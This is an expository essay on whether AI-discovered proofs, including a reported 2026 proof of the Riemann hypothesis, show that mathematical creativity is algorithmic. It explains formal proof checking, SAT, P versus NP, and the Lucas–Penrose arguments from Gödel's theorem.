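# Does AI Mathematics Show That Mathematical Creativity Is Algorithmic? Proof Discovery and P versus NP

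## Proofs, proof checkers and the P versus NP question

P versus NP is an open problem in theoretical computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Finding a mathematical proof seems to be such a problem. A computer can check a fully written-out proof line by line, but mathematicians have spent decades, sometimes centuries, looking for the proof of a single statement.

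Machines now find such proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof by Anthropic's AI models of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers. Some people conclude that finding proofs was always a mechanical task, and that mathematicians' apparent creativity was an algorithm at work. Others cite P versus NP in reply. Most specialists expect that finding solutions is, in general, far harder than checking them, and if that holds for proofs, discovery should stay difficult for both machines and people. The two sides often mean different things by "mechanical" and "hard", although both words have exact meanings in logic and computer science.

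### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A proof in a journal is an argument for experts, who supply the steps that the author thought too obvious to write down. A formal proof leaves nothing out. The usual definition goes back about a century to the German mathematician David Hilbert, and Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates it. A formal proof is a sequence of statements. Each one either belongs to a list of axioms fixed in advance, or follows from two earlier lines, of which one is some statement A and the other is "if A, then B"; from these the author may write down B. The last line is the theorem. In a toy system whose axioms include lines 1, 2 and 4, this is a complete formal proof that 12 is even:

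1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is divisible by 2.
3. 12 is divisible by 2. (from 1 and 2)
4. If 12 is divisible by 2, then 12 is even.
5. 12 is even. (from 3 and 4)

A program can check this without any knowledge of numbers. For line 5, it looks through the axioms, finds no match, and then looks for two earlier lines that fit the rule, comparing them symbol by symbol. In a proof of n lines, there are fewer than n² pairs to try for each line, so fewer than n³ in all. For a thousand lines, that is fewer than a billion comparisons, which a computer can do easily. But the program doesn't help with writing the proof. Somebody had to think of going from 4 to 2 on the way to "even", and in a real proof there is no limit to the choices at each line. The difference in effort between checking a solution and finding one is the verification-discovery gap.

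Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in Hilbert's format, and the length of formal proofs is a good enough reason. Software made such proofs practical. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean, a programming language and proof checker, in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct. An author states a theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof, usually with commands that generate many small steps at once. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, must then check the result before it counts as proved. The kernel checks the proof in the same way regardless of how the author found it.

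Lean's rules differ in form from Hilbert's but are of the same kind. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, Lean can prove exactly what standard set theory can prove with one added axiom, that there are infinitely many infinite sets of a certain enormous size.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the Riemann hypothesis proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at a line a second, day and night. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of the newer kernels checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalized mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

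Mechanical checking can still go wrong in the kernel or in the statement of the theorem. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a programming error in its kernel. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), and Lean now comes with four additional kernels for rechecking. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, warns in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that an author who codes a theorem wrongly may get a valid proof of the wrong statement. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, though not the millions of lines beneath them.

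### Satisfiability, and what counts as fast

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgment. Alan Turing made this exact in 1936 with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a device can run every procedure people would informally call an algorithm, and Nesterov knows of no seriously proposed counterexample. A neural network also runs an algorithm in this sense, because it performs a long series of multiplications and other simple operations on numbers, even if no human can explain how it gets its answers.

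Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, deals mostly with decision problems. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about infinitely many possible inputs, such as "is this whole number prime?" A single question such as "is 91 prime?" has no difficulty in this sense, because a program that just prints "no" answers it correctly.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula built from variables that can each be true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here is a formula with three variables:

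(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or not-z)

Setting x = true, y = false and z = true satisfies the formula. The first bracket is true because x is true, the second because z is true, and the third because y is false. These three values are enough to prove that the formula is satisfiable. Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, and each of the three brackets rules out exactly one, which leaves five that work. If the formula contained all eight possible brackets of this type, every assignment would make one of them false, and the answer would be "no".

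With 100 variables, checking an assignment is still trivial, since a formula with 400 brackets of three variables each takes about 1,200 lookups. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

That figure is for the crudest method, and there are cleverer ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by AI, that an algorithm can solve SAT with brackets of any fixed size in far fewer steps than researchers had thought possible. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the main factor in the running time for n variables as 2 raised to a multiple of n log log n/√(log n). For large n that exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, but the running time still outgrows every fixed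 power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so it qualifies. The criterion is crude. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the obvious objection that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be much faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though only the second runs in polynomial time. He defends the criterion because such cases have seldom come up and because nearly any change in the design of the machine leaves the classification the same. The criterion is also convenient because a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program still runs in polynomial time.

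### P, NP and NP-complete problems

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Written out, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial p such that

the answer for input x is "yes" ⇔ there is a certificate w, of length at most p(|x|), for which V accepts the pair (x, w),

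where |x| is the length of x. For SAT the certificate is the satisfying assignment. The definition requires nothing comparable for "no" answers, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would show every unsatisfiable formula to be unsatisfiable. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem unaided may ignore the certificate. P versus NP is the question whether the converse holds, that is, whether P = NP.

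SAT is especially important because other problems can be translated into it. One example is deciding whether three colors are enough to color a map so that neighboring countries always have different colors. For each country, we introduce three variables, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue", and a bracket requiring at least one of them to be true. For each shared border, we add three brackets, which rule out both countries being red, both being green and both being blue. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when the map has such a coloring, and writing it down takes little time. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for map coloring.

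Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP translates into SAT in this way, and Leonid Levin proved it independently. This works because checking a certificate is a computation made of simple on-off steps, which a formula of reasonable length can describe, with variables standing for the unknown certificate. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate would pass. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT was the first known NP-complete problem, and there are now tens of thousands. Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all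 the groups. A polynomial-time algorithm for any single NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

### What Church and Turing ruled out in 1936

Besides a way of checking proofs, Hilbert hoped for an algorithm that could determine whether any given mathematical statement had a proof. Dean and Naibo note in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* that a 1928 textbook by Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the "main problem of mathematical logic". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that no such algorithm exists.

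In modern terms, Turing's argument begins by supposing that a program H could determine, for any program, whether it would eventually stop when given its own text as input. Then one could write a program D that runs H on its input and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "never stops". When given its own text, D stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing's argument then translates "this program stops" into a logical statement that has a proof exactly when the program does stop. An algorithm for deciding provability could therefore be used to build H, so no such algorithm exists. Dean and Naibo point out that this result applies to all of present-day mathematics, because a finite list of axioms is enough to formalize it.

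Yet half of what Hilbert wanted is easy. A program can generate every string of symbols in order of length and run a proof checker on each. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. If not, the search never ends. The program can't safely stop at any point, because a proof might be one symbol longer than anything tried so far. No algorithm can work out from the statement alone how long to search, because the search could then decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do.

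If the length of the proof is limited, the problem becomes decidable and the 1936 theorem no longer applies. There are only 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a program can try them all and answer "no" with certainty if none is a proof. But Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer finishes this search. Whether a much faster method exists is the P versus NP question again, because bounded proof search, which means deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, is NP-complete.

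### Where the question stands

Nobody has proved P = NP or P ≠ NP. In a primer posted on Computational Complexity on December 3, 2026, Fortnow calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been settled. He firmly believes that P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm would have to find rare solutions among a huge number of candidates with almost no structure to guide it, but he concedes that this is not a proof. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

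Most of the field believes that P ≠ NP. In the third of Gasarch's polls, published in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 109 of 124 respondents (88%) said so, up from 83% in 2012 and 61% in 2002. The respondents were volunteers, and not all of them were specialists. The share was 99% among those who, in Gasarch's judgment, had thought about the problem a lot (Computational Complexity, *And the winner is Harambe!*, 2019).

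The poll predates the AI proofs of 2026, but those proofs have barely changed the view of at least one prominent specialist. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the October result on SAT and 95% after it. It rose to 96% in November, when AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue in which computations consist of additions and multiplications. That theorem does not imply P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs may be much more powerful than algebraic ones, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Aaronson and Fortnow disagree more about timing. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, whether by humans or machines, while Aaronson will not rule out one within weeks.

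### Two questions about machines and proofs

"Can machines do mathematics?" may mean "Can a program do what mathematicians do?" This question concerns the statements people work on, a finite collection so far, and the standard is performance comparable to that of humans. It may also mean "Can one efficient program prove, without fail, everything that has a short proof?" This second question covers every statement that anyone could write in a formal language, nearly all of which no mathematician will ever look at. Because bounded proof search is NP-complete, the answer to the second question is yes exactly if P = NP. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) states that if P = NP, one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

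The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. P might equal NP because of an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which would settle the second question but would not help anyone prove a theorem. Or P might differ from NP while programs do very well on the problems people care about, a possibility that Fortnow also raises. Mathematicians have never had an efficient method for proving every statement that has a short proof, and a program could match the best of them on every problem they have attempted without having such a method either.

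## What it would mean for mathematical creativity to be algorithmic

People who call mathematical creativity algorithmic are making a claim about mathematicians as well as machines, and they may mean at least four things by it:

- Some program could produce the proofs that people produce.
- The human mind itself works by computation when it finds a proof.
- Mathematicians find proofs by a method that someone could write down and teach.
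- One efficient procedure finds every proof of reasonable length.

If mathematicians follow a complete written method, they are following an algorithm, so their minds compute, at least while they follow it. If their minds compute, some program could produce their proofs. Neither implication holds in reverse. An efficient procedure for finding a short proof of any statement that has one exists if and only if P = NP, but we would learn nothing from its existence about how people think.

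Arguments about AI often move from one of these claims to another without the further premise needed to connect them. Some people conclude from the AI proofs of 2026 that the mind computes, although the proofs show only what programs can produce. Others note that nobody can teach a student how to have a good idea, and conclude that the mind does not compute.

### A list of proofs is already a program

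Taken literally, the claim that some program could produce the proofs people produce is trivially true. Mathematicians have published a finite number of proofs, so a programmer could store every theorem and its proof in a table and add a few lines of code to look them up. Given "there are infinitely many primes", the program would print Euclid's proof. The program needs no creativity, because Euclid already found the proof. Future proofs will also be finite in number unless humanity lasts forever, so a table of those exists too in the mathematical sense, though nobody can write it now.

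Aaronson applies the same idea to conversation. Suppose two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them is convinced the other has a mind. There are only finitely many possible conversations up to that length, so a finite table could list what a particular person would say next after every possible beginning. The table would be much too large to fit inside the observable universe, but a computer in Turing's sense could use it to imitate that person perfectly. Aaronson concludes that if there is a fundamental obstacle to a machine's passing as human, it would have to concern the time, memory or program length the machine needs, rather than computability.

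According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Boyer argued in 1983 that a machine could copy any person's output, because that output is finite. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could still do, not what that person will have done by the end of their life. His reply is a fair answer to a table of the proofs a person actually produces, but it is less effective against Aaronson's table, which has an entry for every conversation that could take place within the limit, including those that never will.

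The claim becomes interesting if we require the program to solve problems that nobody had solved when its authors wrote it, to be small enough to store, and to finish in a reasonable time. A table of known proofs is useless for new problems, a table of all possible proofs is too big, and trying every string of symbols in order takes far too long. A table compiled in October 2026 could not have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the AI models that found one were doing something that no table or exhaustive search could do. The interesting version of the claim is therefore true, at least for the problems they have solved.

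### From AI proofs to human minds

The argument from these successes to a conclusion about people goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are algorithms.
2. They have produced proofs that would count as creative if a person had written them.
3. So an algorithm can produce such proofs.
4. So human mathematicians produce such proofs by means of an algorithm.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third, which is a substantial claim. The logician Solomon Feferman criticized many arguments against machine intelligence, but even he thought that understanding was essential to mathematical thought and that machines could not share it. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), he described mathematicians as arriving at proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and thought it ridiculous to suppose that they mechanically generate one proof after another until they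 find the right one. He was surely right about that, but today's AI systems don't work that way either, so he was contrasting mathematicians with just one particularly bad algorithm.

The fourth line does not follow from the third. Even if an algorithm can do something, others may do it without using one. The argument needs another premise, and there are a few candidates.

One possible premise is that whatever produces the same output must work in the same way. Aaronson has an example that makes this hard to believe, although he uses it for another purpose. A person can multiply 43 by 37 by noticing that it is (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9 = 1591, while a pocket calculator gets 1591 by a different route. Both routes are algorithms, so the example leaves open a weaker premise, that if an algorithm produces the same output as some process, the process is also some kind of algorithm. But the lookup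 table refutes this as well. For any finite record of anything, there is a program that prints it, so if matching a program's output were enough to make a process algorithmic, we would know that every process in the universe is algorithmic without having examined any of them.

Limits on a program's size narrow the ways it could work. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass as human without understanding anything. Aaronson reports the common reply that this is easy to imagine for a gigantic lookup table, but that a compact program could pass only if it represented abstract concepts internally and could learn and reason. If that is right, a program that proves new theorems shares some broad features with a mathematician. It would still be an open question whether those features consist of computation in the mathematician.

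A more promising premise rests on inference to the best explanation. Both people and AI systems now find deep proofs, and AI systems certainly compute, so the simplest hypothesis is that people do too. But the two cases are not independent, because AI models learn from an enormous amount of text that mathematicians wrote. If mathematicians had some ability that no program has, their papers would contain its results, and a program might learn a great deal from those papers without having the ability itself. So the success of AI is roughly what one would expect on either hypothesis. Detailed similarities between how people and AI systems search for proofs would be better evidence. AI proofs have, however, clearly removed an argument against the view that mathematical creativity is algorithmic. In 1995 one could still say that mathematicians must have something that programs lack, because no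 program found deep proofs.

The last candidate, physicalism, is the view that the mind is nothing more than the physical activity of the brain, and it isn't sufficient either. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts physicalism, though he is perhaps the best-known opponent of the idea that minds are computers. In *Emperor's new mind*, Penrose (1990) holds that mental states depend on the same physical laws that govern inanimate objects, and then asks whether those laws are computable. It follows that a program could do what a brain does only if we add the premise that a computer could simulate all the relevant physics. With that premise, the conclusion doesn't depend on the AI proofs and would have followed just as well in 1950.

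Mechanism about the mind is the thesis that a computer program could do everything that a human mind does. Even if it is true, the mind might not work by computation. A computer can simulate a thunderstorm, for example, but a thunderstorm does not work by running a program. Feferman quotes a remark by the logician George Boolos that to say a Turing machine may represent the mind leaves "entirely open just how it is so represented". Mechanism is therefore weaker than the claim that the mind works by computation. If mechanism is false, the stronger claim is false as well, so mechanism is the natural target for anyone who wants to show that mathematicians are not computers.

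### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The most famous attack on mechanism relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let F be a formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly if F does not prove it. Suppose F did prove G(F). Checking a proof is a routine calculation that F can reproduce, so F would also prove that G(F) has a proof in F. But this amounts to the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. F therefore does not prove G(F), which means that G(F) is true.

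Gödel's second theorem follows because this reasoning can be formalized in F, so F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which we have just seen a consistent F cannot do. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes mechanism false. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and initial assumptions, so someone could write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The theorems of that system would be the statements that the machine can produce as true. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model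 of a mind.

Lucas points out that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Even if an engineer built in a procedure that kept adding Gödel sentences forever, a finite rule would have to specify that procedure, so the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence too. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that a person can triumph in this way over only one machine at a time, never over all of them at once. Lucas replies that he needs only one at a time, because a mechanist has to name a particular machine as equivalent to the mind, and he will have an answer to whichever one the mechanist names.

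The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. The ordinary rules of logic allow one to prove anything from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine has no unprovable Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that people who find a contradiction in their beliefs try to get rid of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would go on to assert anything. Our inconsistencies, he writes, are "mistakes rather than set policies". This plausibly describes people, but it doesn't rule out a contradiction that nobody has found yet. Lucas admits that this happened with naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

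But the argument has a problem even if people are perfectly consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes a conditional: if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. The machine can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, which the machine cannot prove, a person has to know that F is consistent. Most people are happy to assume this for familiar systems such as elementary arithmetic. The system that matters here, though, reproduces everything a human mathematician can do, and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to think that we could recognize such a system as consistent if we were shown it. It might be as complicated as the brain. If we are machines of this sort, we should expect to be unable to see that our own Gödel sentence is true, and Lucas has given no evidence that we can.

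Lucas replies that people can argue informally, from outside a system, that it is consistent, and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The first reply works for systems we can step outside of, but it isn't clear how anyone could step outside their own mind. The second doesn't show that we are consistent, let alone that we know we are, because an assumption we have to make could still be false.

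### Penrose's versions

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to repair it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He was more careful than Lucas about what follows directly from Gödel's theorem. He concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound, meaning that it accepts only true statements. His critics mostly grant this, but answer that mathematicians may be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

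Penrose finds this hard to believe. He argues that if an algorithm captured our reasoning, we could look at it as a list of axioms and rules. We would see that each axiom is true, and we would hardly rely on rules that seemed dubious to us, so we would see that the whole system is sound. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a brain does not come as a tidy list of axioms and rules. A general method can convert any such program into one, but the resulting rules may be about as complicated as the whole program.

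Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind*, is blunter and calls the argument a mathematical fallacy. He points out that Penrose considers programs simple enough for us to grasp fully and programs too complex for anyone to write down, but nothing in between. His example is a program the size of the New York telephone book. We could print it without having any idea whether it outputs only correct proofs. Our failure to prove it sound would not be suspicious, because that is normal for a large program.

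*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not depend on inspecting the program. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F". Then the Gödel sentence G(F′) must be true. I worked this out using only F and the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it too. But by Gödel's theorem it can't. So I am not F, whatever F may be.

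Chalmers thinks this one is free of the obvious flaws. The weak point, in his view, is "I know that I am sound", and he shows that a belief of this kind leads to a contradiction all by itself. Take any reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, can draw simple inferences, and is aware of its own beliefs. By Gödel's technique there is a sentence G for which the reasoner can prove

G ⇔ I do not believe G.

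Let G be a statement equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe G." If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it believes G. It would also believe that it does not believe G, since this follows from G, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. Now suppose that the reasoner is certain of its own consistency. It concludes that it does not believe G. But this is equivalent to G, so it now believes G and has contradicted itself. This argument does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. A mind with noncomputational powers would reach the same contradiction, so the contradiction that Penrose found gives no reason to reject the assumption that the reasoner is a computer.

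Penrose (1996) replied in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* that he needs self-trust only for statements that a given program never halts. The troublesome sentence about beliefs is not of this type, and a reasoner may consistently trust itself about statements that are. He imagines a being that announces exactly the true statements of this type and privately believes that its announcements are always true. This example answers Chalmers's charge that self-trust is always contradictory, but it doesn't show that human beings are in the same position. A mechanist can say that mathematicians are usually right about which programs never halt, but have no infallible knowledge that they are always right.

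The historical record supports the mechanist here. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Penrose answers that such mistakes can be corrected, and that he is interested in what mathematicians could perceive in principle. Putnam objects that this describes an ideal mathematician. If no program captures that ideal, that would be a fact about standards of correctness, not about how anyone's brain works. Penrose concedes that it may not seem unreasonable for actual mathematicians to be computational even if their ideal is not, though he wonders how they get so close to it. Putnam adds that Gödel's theorem does not apply to a program that can revise its conclusions about what it has proved.

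Even logicians who doubt that the mind is a computer can find these arguments unconvincing. Feferman, for example, was convinced that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible, but he reported that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his conviction.

### What Gödel himself concluded

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorem: either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number solutions of equations. To see why, suppose that the arithmetical statements people could ever prove are exactly the theorems of some sound system F. Then G(F) is true, but nobody could ever prove it. We can restate G(F) as the claim that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. A mechanist can accept that such problems exist.

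*Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg 2020) recounts that Gödel told students as early as 1939 that a machine would never replace the human mind, and that in the 1970s he still rejected the possibility of number-theoretic problems that no human mind could decide. He hoped that mathematicians would keep finding new axioms about ever larger infinite sets as they came to understand the concept of a set better, and that this process would not be mechanical. But he admitted that the process was not yet a well-defined procedure. His preference for the first alternative therefore rested on a hope about the future of set theory, and his theorem does not favor that alternative over the other.

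Boolos also warned that the step from a theorem about machines to a disjunction about minds is less secure than it looks, because it isn't obvious what it means for a mind to be a finite machine. It is a considerable idealization to suppose that what humans can prove is exactly the theorems of one fixed system, since actual people die, get bored and make mistakes.

### Whether AI proofs refute Lucas and Penrose

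An AI proof of a famous conjecture does not contradict anything in Lucas's paper. He wrote in 1961 that machines could already produce truths of arithmetic far better than people in many respects, and he expected them to improve. For his argument, he needed only one thing a given machine could not do, and he agreed that this one thing was rather trivial.

A proof checked in Lean also could not be the kind of counterexample he asks for. Every such proof belongs to one fixed formal system, and if that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. The same is true of nearly everything that human mathematicians publish, though. Feferman notes that logicians have shown how to formalize most everyday mathematics in systems much weaker than full set theory. If people do have a special power to see beyond every formal system, they hardly ever use it when proving theorems.

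In 1939, Turing distinguished intuition from ingenuity. In Sieg's account, intuition is the ability to recognize new rules of inference as valid, and ingenuity is the ability to work out which steps will help prove a particular statement. Gödel's theorem shows that no fixed set of rules can replace intuition entirely. But most of what people admire in a great proof is ingenuity, and AI systems have now displayed it. Even if Lucas is completely right about minds and machines, a program could still discover a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

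Under Lucas's definition of a machine, no performance by a computer could count against him. If a computer gave the right answer about its own Gödel sentence, he says, it would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and its builders would have created a mind. Aaronson raises a similar difficulty. It is easy to program a computer to say that it believes a certain system is consistent, and perhaps to answer questions about its reasons. A critic who says that this doesn't count, because the computer doesn't really understand, is no longer proposing a test that people pass and computers fail.

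Penrose has more at stake, at least on some readings. According to the London Review of Books review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he claims that computers can't even imitate the input and output of a human brain. If that was the claim, the AI proofs are strong evidence against it in the field he chose. But in a passage that Aaronson quotes, Penrose denies having argued that a mathematician's output is impossible to simulate, since a computer might get everything right by luck, though the odds against it would be enormous. Luck is not a serious explanation of the AI proofs. Number theorists have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain program never halts, which is the type of statement his argument concerns. A computer program proved the hypothesis, and anyone can check the proof.

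This weakens Penrose's supporting considerations, although his core argument still depends on whether the replies of Chalmers and Putnam succeed. Penrose thought it very hard to see how natural selection or deliberate engineering could have produced an algorithm capable of advanced mathematics if nobody could recognize the algorithm as sound. An AI model is a large file of numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers whether its next proof will be correct. Putnam accused Penrose of overlooking programs this opaque, and companies now sell them. These models make mistakes and have not been shown to match the ideal mathematician Penrose had in mind, but they make an opaque algorithm for mathematics much less far-fetched than it seemed in 1994.

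### Legible and illegible algorithms

The telephone-book program also shows how the mind could work by computation even though no one can write down its method. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, calls such an algorithm illegible, meaning that it is so complicated that a human would find it next to impossible to discover and implement. Long multiplication is legible, but he suspects that strong players of the board game Go use an illegible algorithm to pick their moves.

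Azerbayev was responding to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had announced a project to build a theorem prover out of explicit rules modeled on how people reason. Gowers started from the fact that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, and asked how people nevertheless prove so many theorems. He answered that they choose statements that interest them, rather than arbitrary ones, and look for proofs that give some understanding. If researchers could say what sets these statements and proofs apart, and why people can find them, they might be able to program a computer to find them too.

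Azerbayev expected the questions to be fruitful and the program to fail. One reason was the history of AI. Researchers had tried to write down the rules for vision, speech, language and board games, but each new rule revealed more exceptions. Machine learning succeeded instead, by searching a vast number of possible computer programs for one that does the task well. He thought the possibilities in a search for proofs were probably more complicated than those in Go, though he allowed that Gowers might discover otherwise.

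His other reason comes from teaching. If there were a legible method for proving theorems, teaching it directly would be the best way to teach mathematics, and so many people have taught the subject for so long that somebody should have found a good part of it. Well-known guides such as George Pólya's *How to Solve It* have not led to steadily more detailed descriptions of how the best mathematicians find proofs. Students still learn mainly by doing many exercises.

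This is good evidence that any method someone could write down and teach covers at most a small part of what mathematicians do. Feferman, who also mentions Pólya, says that there are no general rules for finding proofs, and he took this as a sign that mathematical thought is not mechanical. But AI models find proofs by running algorithms, and nobody can extract from them a set of rules that a student could follow. So the absence of teachable rules does not show that there is no algorithm, nor does it show that there is one, since a mind that did not compute at all might be just as hard to describe.

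Azerbayev describes machine learning as a search for a "functional equivalent" of whatever people do. Two functionally equivalent programs may have little in common internally, so even a perfect artificial mathematician might not contain the human method in any form. Aaronson raises a further possibility, which he credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai: an efficient program might exist that does everything a person can do, but finding it would take an astronomical amount of computation. People would then be machines that no one could build a copy of. This now looks unlikely for theorem proving, because training has already found programs that prove what mathematicians could not.

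## Why finding a short proof is an NP-complete problem

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In a letter of March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel asked the mathematician how quickly a machine could find short proofs. This was fifteen years before Cook published his theorem about SAT, but the letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2010) remarks in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* that one can see Gödel's question as the first formulation of P versus NP.

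In the letter, F is a formula of first-order logic, the standard formal language with "for all", "there is", "and", "or" and "not". Gödel notes that it is easy to construct a Turing machine that determines whether F has a proof of n symbols. It could simply try every string of that length. Let ψ(F, n) be the number of steps the machine takes. Some formulas take longer than others, so Gödel considers the slowest case for each n:

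φ(n) = max ψ(F, n), where the maximum is over all formulas F.

The maximum is finite even though there are infinitely many formulas. A proof ends with the formula it proves, so the machine can reject any formula of more than n symbols without reading to its end. Gödel wanted to know how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine.

With an alphabet of 50 symbols, trying every string of length n takes 50ⁿ attempts. If φ(n) grew only like kn or kn², for some constant k, Gödel thought that machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. To find out whether a conjecture S is true, a mathematician would write down two formulas, "if the axioms hold, then S" and "if the axioms hold, then not S". They would choose n so large that nobody could use a longer proof, perhaps a billion symbols, and run the machine on both formulas.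 At that length, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take one second to perform n² steps. If either formula had a proof of at most n symbols, the mathematician would have an answer. If neither did, there would be no point in thinking more about S, at least with these axioms. The theorem of Church and Turing does not rule out such a machine, because it concerns proofs of unlimited length.

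Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly, partly because other problems allow equally large savings over trial and error. For example, suppose we want to know whether there is a whole number whose square leaves remainder 3 when divided by 97. Trial and error could take 96 attempts. Because 97 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, a theorem called quadratic reciprocity lets us swap the two primes and ask instead whether some square leaves the same remainder as 97 when divided by 3. That remainder is 1, which is itself a square, so the answer is yes. (One such number is 10, since 100 = 97 + 3.) For a large prime N, this method takes roughly log N steps instead of N. A proof search that took kn steps instead of 50ⁿ would save just as much, because log(50ⁿ) is a constant times n.

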